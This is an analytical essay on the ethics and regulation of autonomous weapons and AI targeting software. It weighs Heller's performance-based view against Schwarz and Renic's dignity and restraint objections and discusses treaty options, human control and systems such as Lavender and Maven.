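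They argue that autonomous weapons fail this standard for two reasons. First, the weapons can't recognise everything that bears on whether a person may rightly be killed, especially in cities and in counterterrorism, where few targets wear uniforms. Second, a machine has no conception of itself or of the person it acts on, so it cannot treat anyone as more than an object. Better sensors might weaken the first reason but would not affect the second.

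Heller had already argued that the dignity objection is far too broad. People under a B-52 at 25,000 feet are as anonymous to its crew as a drone's victims are to its commander, and artillery crews often fire into an area without knowing who is there. In their 2025 reply, Schwarz and Renic say that these cases still involve someone who understands what killing a person means and can take responsibility for it, even without knowing who the person is.

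This is a fair distinction, but it doesn't fully separate the two cases, since the commander who launches an autonomous weapon also understands what killing means. To keep the distinction, Schwarz and Renic need to say that this understanding must be present when the weapon picks its victim, not just at launch. They suggest this when they ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment, but they don't say how long the gap can be before it matters. The difference from artillery seems to be one of degree, since a shell lands within minutes, whereas an autonomous weapon might search for hours while the people below come and go.

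### The exchange with Heller

The *Harvard National Security Journal* published Heller's article in 2023. In May 2025 it ran replies from Schwarz and Renic and from the legal scholar Marta Bo, followed by Heller's rejoinder. The tone was friendly (Schwarz and Renic write that they "know and like Kevin"), but the disagreement was deep.

Schwarz and Renic mainly object that Heller compares real soldiers, with all their faults, to an idealised machine. To show that computers can recognise objects as well as people can, he cited a Chinese company's system that sorted photos of consumer products with 94.78% accuracy. For spotting guns, he relied on a figure of nearly 95% from a promotional video for a product meant to find concealed weapons in places such as shopping malls and hotels. Battlefields, by contrast, have smoke, camouflage and enemies who try to fool the sensors. Schwarz and Renic call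 the belief that machines will one day behave better than soldiers "an article of faith".

Heller, in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, concedes that distrust of the companies is justified, but says his argument doesn't require a perfect machine. He argues that an army may use an autonomous weapon only in situations where it would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers would, and that the state that wants to use it has to show this. Whether a weapon passes this test is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the situation. Heller thinks machines might pass fairly soon in the air and at sea, but that in close fighting in dense cities they could take decades to pass, or never do so.

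He also thinks that machines will be easier to improve. An army can put an autonomous weapon through far more training scenarios than a soldier, who needs to eat and sleep. Fear of death is one of the main things that distort soldiers' judgement, but no exercise can reproduce it realistically, and machines don't need training to cope with it. Scientists have already reduced bias in AI systems outside the military.

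Schwarz and Renic offer little to counter Heller's evidence on soldiers. They complain that he treats people as "irredeemably" flawed and war as an engineering problem, but they don't show that training can correct the flaws. Their criticism of his evidence on machines is much stronger, and Heller answers it mainly by lowering the standard a machine has to meet. That is reasonable, but he still needs data showing that some weapon meets it. Their account of the limits of computer vision also describes the technology as it was when they wrote, and it has since advanced.

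Bo (2025) argues in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* that both sides lack good statistics on how often soldiers misidentify targets, so nobody knows what error rate a machine would have to beat. Most militaries also plan to combine people with AI, so many errors will come from the combination. Heller replies that psychologists have studied soldiers' decisions under realistic stress and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. Those studies show that stress makes soldiers perform worse, but they don't compare soldiers with a machine doing the same job, which Heller's test requires.

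Schwarz and Renic also disagree with Heller about what the law requires of a soldier. Heller says that its main rules depend on things anyone can see, such as an enemy uniform, which makes someone a target, or raised hands, which protect them. Schwarz and Renic think that this captures the letter of the law but misses its ethos. Heller seems right about a uniformed soldier in open country, but he admits that other cases, such as two boys playing with toy guns, need human judgement.

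Heller's most pointed complaint is that his critics Schwarz and Renic never say whether better machines would change their minds. They sometimes seem to reject any comparison between people and machines, and at other times seem to predict that machines will do worse. Heller says the first position would have them ban a weapon even if it killed fewer civilians, while the second means they should be willing to drop their objection if the prediction proves false.

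They partly answer this. In 2023 they wrote that the problem with autonomous weapons is that the weapons lack the capacity to meet moral standards at all, rather than that they would fall short too often, which people constantly do. In 2025 they defended critics who hold that machines and people are too different to judge by the same measure of effectiveness, but argued that autonomous weapons would be a flawed solution even by that measure. They therefore object both in principle and on performance, and better machines would remove only the second objection.

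Schwarz and Renic don't say whether their objection in principle would still hold if autonomous weapons saved a very large number of lives, so Heller is right to press them. Heller quotes three philosophers who have moral doubts about autonomous weapons but accept that cutting civilian deaths from 10,000 to 1,000 might well outweigh those doubts.

He is less fair when he says that his own position is falsifiable and theirs is not. No experiment could refute his premise that the number of deaths should settle the matter, because that is a moral principle too. And researchers could test Renic and Schwarz's claim about restraint, for example by checking whether units with autonomous weapons widen their target categories over time or call off fewer doubtful attacks.

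Heller also asks why letting machines kill would lead to more violence, and says his critics leave the logic unstated. The 2023 article explains it at length, using Kelman. The 2025 reply cites that article but only alludes to its argument, and Heller's rejoinder never addresses cold violence, which is his critics' most distinctive argument.

### A lasting ban or a provisional one

The law a government should want depends on which of these objections it accepts. If the problem is that today's machines mistake civilians for soldiers, a prohibition makes sense only until they stop doing so. A treaty on this basis might include regular reviews, or an exception for weapons that pass agreed tests.

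Heller goes further, arguing in a footnote that if a state could reduce civilian casualties by using an autonomous weapon instead of soldiers, it would be legally obliged to do so. He bases this on the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires armies to take constant care to spare civilians. Even Christof Heyns, a former UN investigator and a prominent critic of the weapons, accepted that there might be such a duty. On the performance view, then, a type of weapon that was once forbidden could become compulsory as it improved.

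An objection in principle supports a permanent prohibition. If it is wrong to let a system select a person whose worth it cannot understand, it remains wrong however well the system performs in tests. But the dignity argument applies only to weapons that target people. It provides little reason to ban the radar-hunting drone, so it fits the two-tier approach better than a total ban.

Renic and Schwarz's argument about restraint supports an intermediate position, a ban that lasts until there is evidence that armies with autonomous weapons stayed as careful as before. Such evidence would undermine the argument. Better sensors would not, and might strengthen it, because people defer more readily to a machine that is usually right. Heller sees no harm in deferring to an accurate machine, but a machine can accurately match people to a category that someone has drawn too broadly, and a deferential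 operator is unlikely to question the category.

In *Programmed to Obey*, an article on human control and the limits of law, the lawyers Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) take no position on whether autonomous weapons can outperform people, because they think their argument applies either way. Renic and Schwarz use both arguments that depend on the weapons' performance and arguments that don't. This may help them persuade more governments now, but it could cause problems later if states join a treaty for different reasons. A government that joined because the weapons were inaccurate would have a reason to leave once they improved, much as Finland and its neighbours moved to leave the landmine treaty when their circumstances changed.

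## What rules would Renic's argument require?

In "Crimes of Dispassion", Renic and Schwarz condemn autonomous killing but do not propose a law against it. They end by advising anyone who wants to regulate or humanise war to "look elsewhere" than autonomous weapons. They offer no treaty text, and they neither endorse the two-tier approach nor call for a total ban. Any rule drawn from the article is therefore an inference, and some of its premises support stricter rules than others.

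### A ban on targeting people

The most useful premise for a lawmaker is that people are entitled not to be hunted by a system that cannot weigh their moral worth. This seems to imply that no army should use autonomous weapons to target people, however good the sensors are. Schwarz and Renic come close to saying this in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025), where they write that machines "must not be empowered with the human decision to identify specific targets".

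The dignity argument is still a moral claim, and governments don't make treaties against everything that is wrong. A government that accepts it might still ask why it should protect enemy soldiers from one kind of weapon when it may lawfully kill them with others. The argument about restraint is a better answer. If autonomous weapons make armies more careless about whom they kill, civilians will suffer too, and much of the law of war already exists to protect civilians.

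A ban on targeting people would no longer be wholly pre-emptive. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a swarm of ten drones that struck a field near Bakhmut about two years earlier and killed at least two combatants. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets and that, in the selected area, "we know everything will be dead". On that description, anyone in the area could be killed just for being there. Even if a stretch of front line contains only soldiers, some of them may be wounded or trying to surrender.

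### Ships, missiles and radars

Weapons aimed only at objects are a harder case. A machine that shoots down an incoming missile without human approval wrongs nobody, because the missile has no dignity and no crew. The same is true of a machine that destroys an unattended radar. But a warship may have two hundred sailors aboard, and if an autonomous torpedo sinks it, they die because the ship's sound matched a stored profile.

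The Red Cross's proposed ban would allow an autonomous torpedo to attack a crewed ship, because the target profile represents the ship and not a person. Renic and Schwarz could defend the same distinction by saying that nobody has sorted the sailors into a category. Yet the torpedo cannot recognize the sailors' moral worth any more than a drone can recognize an infantryman's. Taken strictly, the dignity premise seems to cover every crewed target, so autonomous weapons would be limited to attacking unoccupied objects.

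Some evidence suggests that Renic and Schwarz wouldn't go that far. Heller compared autonomous weapons to the Mark 46, a homing torpedo, and to CAPTOR, a moored mine that released a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Schwarz and Renic reply that these are "not comparable" to the systems that most concern critics, which would use AI to identify targets from a much broader set of parameters. Submarines have crews too, so the reply suggests that Renic and Schwarz can tolerate some weapons that kill people inside a narrowly defined military object. But they may still object to such weapons even if other systems worry them more, and they don't say how broad the parameters may become.

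The July strike on Zaporizhzhia shows why limits on weapons that target objects matter. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that developers had trained the drones to target fuel canisters, and that one drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded near three people running for shelter. A ban on targeting people would not have covered that weapon. Moffett thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. The Red Cross's rule limiting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature would have excluded fuel canisters as targets, since civilians also use fuel.

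The argument about operators also extends to weapons that attack objects. Renic and Schwarz describe supervisors who lack the awareness to make "meaningful judgements", quoting a study of air defence systems by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts. These systems mostly fire at missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and an American one. The premises seem to support regulating these weapons by limiting place, time and target type, and by requiring supervisors who know enough to intervene.

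### Human control, or a total ban

Renic and Schwarz come nearest to a standard of human control when they say they would prefer that people who do violence understand its context and consequences, recognise when they should relent, and be able to do so. A legal duty to meet these conditions would be demanding. A supervisor with ten seconds to call off an attack would not meet them, and Schwarz and Renic agree with Heller that putting humans on the loop is "no panacea". For weapons that target people, the duty would exclude almost the same systems as a prohibition.

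Güneysu takes the same argument further and concludes that systematic killing is "inevitable and unavoidable, barring a total ban". Güneysu thinks human control will probably be too little and too late. The main evidence is the American "signature strikes" in Pakistan and Afghanistan, in which drone crews attacked groups of men whose behaviour resembled that of terrorists, often without knowing who the men were. Several people watched the video, some from other sites, which should have made it harder for one mistaken interpretation to prevail, but the crews still bombed weddings. Güneysu expects weapons with almost no human contribution to do worse.

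This evidence supports the diagnosis much better than the remedy, because a total ban on autonomous weapons would have affected neither of Güneysu's cases. Human pilots flew the signature strikes, and people approved the targets when Israel used targeting software in Gaza.

Renic and Schwarz also discuss the American drone programme. Officials first justified it as a response to confirmed terrorists "at the highest level", but standards fell as the strikes became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy" and that he had to impose substantial internal reforms. A total ban on autonomous weapons would remove one means of systematic killing but leave armies with others.

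### The Gospel and the human in the loop

In December 2023, Renic and Schwarz applied their argument to a system with people in the loop. The magazine +972 had just reported that the Israeli army was using AI, including a system called the Gospel, to produce bombing targets in Gaza quickly. In *Inhuman-in-the-loop*, Renic and Schwarz acknowledge that the Gospel is not a fully autonomous weapon, because a team of operators, lawyers and others decides whether to strike. They think this should not reassure anyone. They judge such a system by whether the people involved remain committed to decency and restraint.

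They doubt that people can do so for long in such a system, because an operator is unlikely to know what data the software has, how its makers measured success, or how the latest update changed its accuracy. They add that people under time pressure tend to prefer acting to holding back. They also say the army favoured the Gospel because it could generate targets far faster than before, so that "target expansion, not refinement, is the point and outcome". *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) examines the conflicting accounts of Israel's targeting. It quotes this line after describing allegations that the army used the Gospel to track "relatively junior" militants to their family homes.

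Renic and Schwarz relied on press reports, and Gaza is hard to generalise from. They say that Israel had explicitly renounced a more restrictive approach to targeting. An army with such a permissive policy might have killed a great many civilians without AI. They anticipate this objection and answer that a more restrained policy would not automatically solve the problems of speed and scale. That may be true, but we can't tell from Gaza, because the permissive policy and the software were both present. An army that used similar software under strict rules would be a better test.

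### Forty-five seconds and twenty seconds

In their 2025 reply to Heller, Schwarz and Renic cite Katrina Manson's February 2024 report in Bloomberg Businessweek on Project Maven, an American programme that uses AI to find targets in large volumes of data. Manson reported that a person using it could approve "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", which leaves 45 seconds for each target, with no breaks. Schwarz and Renic write that officers are "empowered, and required" to work like this, but Manson's figure is a maximum and doesn't show that anyone had to work that fast.

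In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people as suspected militants. One of his anonymous sources said that officers normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male. Renic quotes this in the January 2026 article as a warning about the bias towards action, but concedes that targeting is not a perfect parallel for decisions to go to war. According to +972, Lavender had marked 37,000 people at its peak. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check them all in about 206 hours, or a little over five working weeks.

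The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorists. In a statement chorrocks quotes in *Virtual Intelligence and the Kill Chain*, it called Lavender "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources". The two accounts conflict over what the software did, but in both a person had to decide whether to attack. The important question for Renic's argument is therefore how carefully that person checked, which outsiders can't verify.

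The time spent on an approval doesn't show whether it was careful. Forty-five seconds may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a radar, especially if analysts have already studied the site, but twenty seconds is far too short to establish from scratch that a man is a fighter and find out who else is asleep in the building. If other people have done that work properly, a quick final approval may be reasonable. The Lavender report is alarming because it describes officers who did not have to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the machine had chosen someone.

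### What a weapons treaty would miss

A treaty banning weapons that attack people without human intervention would still allow an army to use Maven or Lavender, because an officer approves each target. Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, argues that decision-support systems can undermine human judgement as much as autonomous weapons do. Targeting software turns large amounts of data into a recommended target, and the officer who receives it may never see the context needed to judge whether the attack is lawful. The AI company Anthropic made the same distinction as the treaty would when it refused in February 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Villar thinks this refusal may be ethically valuable but doesn't go far enough.

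The boundary is also easy to cross. Bo points out that the two kinds of system work similarly until the moment of attack, and that engineers could modify one that waits for approval so that it attacks without it. A state could join the treaty, keep the approval step in peacetime and remove it during a war. This would break the treaty, but other states might find out only after the attacks had begun.

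These systems are already important to how the United States fights. A Lawfare review of Manson's book on Maven says the software reportedly supported the war against Iran and the capture of Venezuela's president in the first half of 2026. A treaty that left out such software could fail to cover much of the killing that worries Renic and Schwarz.

ICRAC would include target-generating software in the treaty. Villar doesn't call for a ban, and she doesn't object to software that displays information and leaves officers to determine who is a lawful target. Her distinction suggests a narrower rule. States could allow software to gather and present intelligence but not to nominate individual people for attack, or they could require officers to examine the underlying evidence and record their reasons.

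Compliance with either rule would be hard to verify, because investigators can't tell from a bomb crater what an officer saw on a screen. Existing law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify their targets, so checking only that a target is male may well already be illegal. A new rule would help mainly by specifying what verification means when a machine suggests the target.

### Could better recommendations save civilians?

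Restricting targeting software might lead to more deaths. In a footnote, Renic and Schwarz themselves cite a 2018 study by Larry Lewis as finding that human misidentification caused close to half of the civilian casualties that US forces inflicted in Afghanistan. Software that detected a hospital near the aim point, or a second family in the house, could prevent some of these deaths. An officer who quickly accepts an accurate recommendation may also do less harm than one who thinks carefully but makes the wrong decision.

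The best reply is that harm to civilians depends on more than accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army attacks 100 targets and misidentifies 20. It then adopts software that halves the error rate to 10 per cent but finds so many targets that the army attacks 300 and misidentifies 30. Attacks on correctly identified targets can also kill civilians, as when an army bombs a junior militant at home with his children.

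The case for the software is therefore strong when an army uses it to check strikes it would have carried out anyway, and much weaker when the army uses it to find more people to bomb. Renic and Schwarz pay too little attention to the first use. Their argument gives a good reason to restrict software that proposes people as targets, but little reason to restrict software that warns an officer not to attack.

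### Where legal rules stop

In *Beyond Law*, an October 2024 Just Security essay about the wars in the Middle East, Renic and Schwarz call compliance with international law only the minimum that armies owe. They describe a press conference at which a reporter asked whether the exploding pagers in Lebanon fell within the ethical conduct of war. The Pentagon's press secretary, Pat Ryder, replied, "I'm not a lawyer." They worry that officials treat a moral question as if it were only a legal one.

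A rule requiring human approval could have the same effect. An officer could press the button, and the log would record a human decision, without anyone asking whether the army should be bombing so many homes. The essay is about war in general, so applying it to targeting software is an inference.

They see a role for law but want ethics to come both before and after it, and give the landmine treaty as an example. In their account, mines were no more harmful in the 1990s than in earlier decades, but stronger norms about protecting individuals gave campaigners an opportunity. Unlike Renic's 2019 essay, this account gives some reason to hope that systems armies already use can be regulated.

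Schwarz has since gone further on her own. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she proposes asking whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make instruments of violence legally compliant. A court could hardly apply that test, but a parliament could use it when deciding whether to buy a targeting system.

Renic's 2024 article, "Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war", concerns decisions to use force. According to the Centre for Military Studies' *CMS Researcher publishes new article* (2024), he thinks people are right to fear automation bias but should also worry that fast, inflexible and falsely confident advice dulls their sense of violence as tragic. In the abstract of the conference version, *Tragic Reflection, Political Wisdom, and the Future of Algorithmic War* (2024), he says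 the deeper challenge may be the uncritical adoption of AI by political and military institutions. If he is right, protecting an individual official's power to say no won't be enough when the whole ministry treats war as a data problem.

### The January 2026 recommendations

Renic's most direct policy advice also concerns decisions to go to war. He expects governments to use more AI in these decisions and wants to "curtail the worst excesses", so he doesn't propose a prohibition. He makes three recommendations, which this report sorts, by inference, into law, policy and education.

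Renic wants governments to keep time for deliberation. He argues that systems designed for maximum efficiency are brittle, as the breakdown of lean supply chains during the pandemic showed. Leaders need some slack so that they can weigh political, legal and moral considerations when the software can't handle events. National law could provide that slack by requiring a cabinet or parliamentary vote before an attack, with an exception for urgent self-defence. A treaty that set a minimum number of hours would be unrealistic, because a government under missile attack may have only minutes. Armies could apply the same idea to targeting by limiting how many targets an officer approves in an hour. That limit would fit better in military policy than in law, because commanders can adjust policy for different kinds of target.

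He also wants governments to test for "suffocation points", where people can no longer exercise meaningful control over a decision, and he calls for research into which interfaces preserve control in his broad sense, which includes the inclination to reason ethically. This is the recommendation best suited to law. The First Additional Protocol already requires its parties to review whether new weapons are lawful. States could agree to also review software that advises on the use of force, and to test it with the people who will use it.

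The details would belong in military policy. In an exercise, an army could add false recommendations to the list of targets and count how many its officers reject when they have 20 seconds, 45 seconds or five minutes to review each one. The results would also provide some of the evidence that Renic and Schwarz's argument about restraint lacks.

Finally, Renic asks leaders to stop treating war as a problem that the right algorithm could solve. In his example, the 2011 intervention in Libya, AI would surely have correctly predicted a swift victory for NATO. But the prediction would not have shown whether the governments intervening were prepared for the country to collapse afterwards. Military academies and foreign ministries can teach this lesson, though the law cannot force leaders to believe it. Legal safeguards may still depend on leaders believing it, because those who think software has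 already found the answer will see deliberation as a waste of time.
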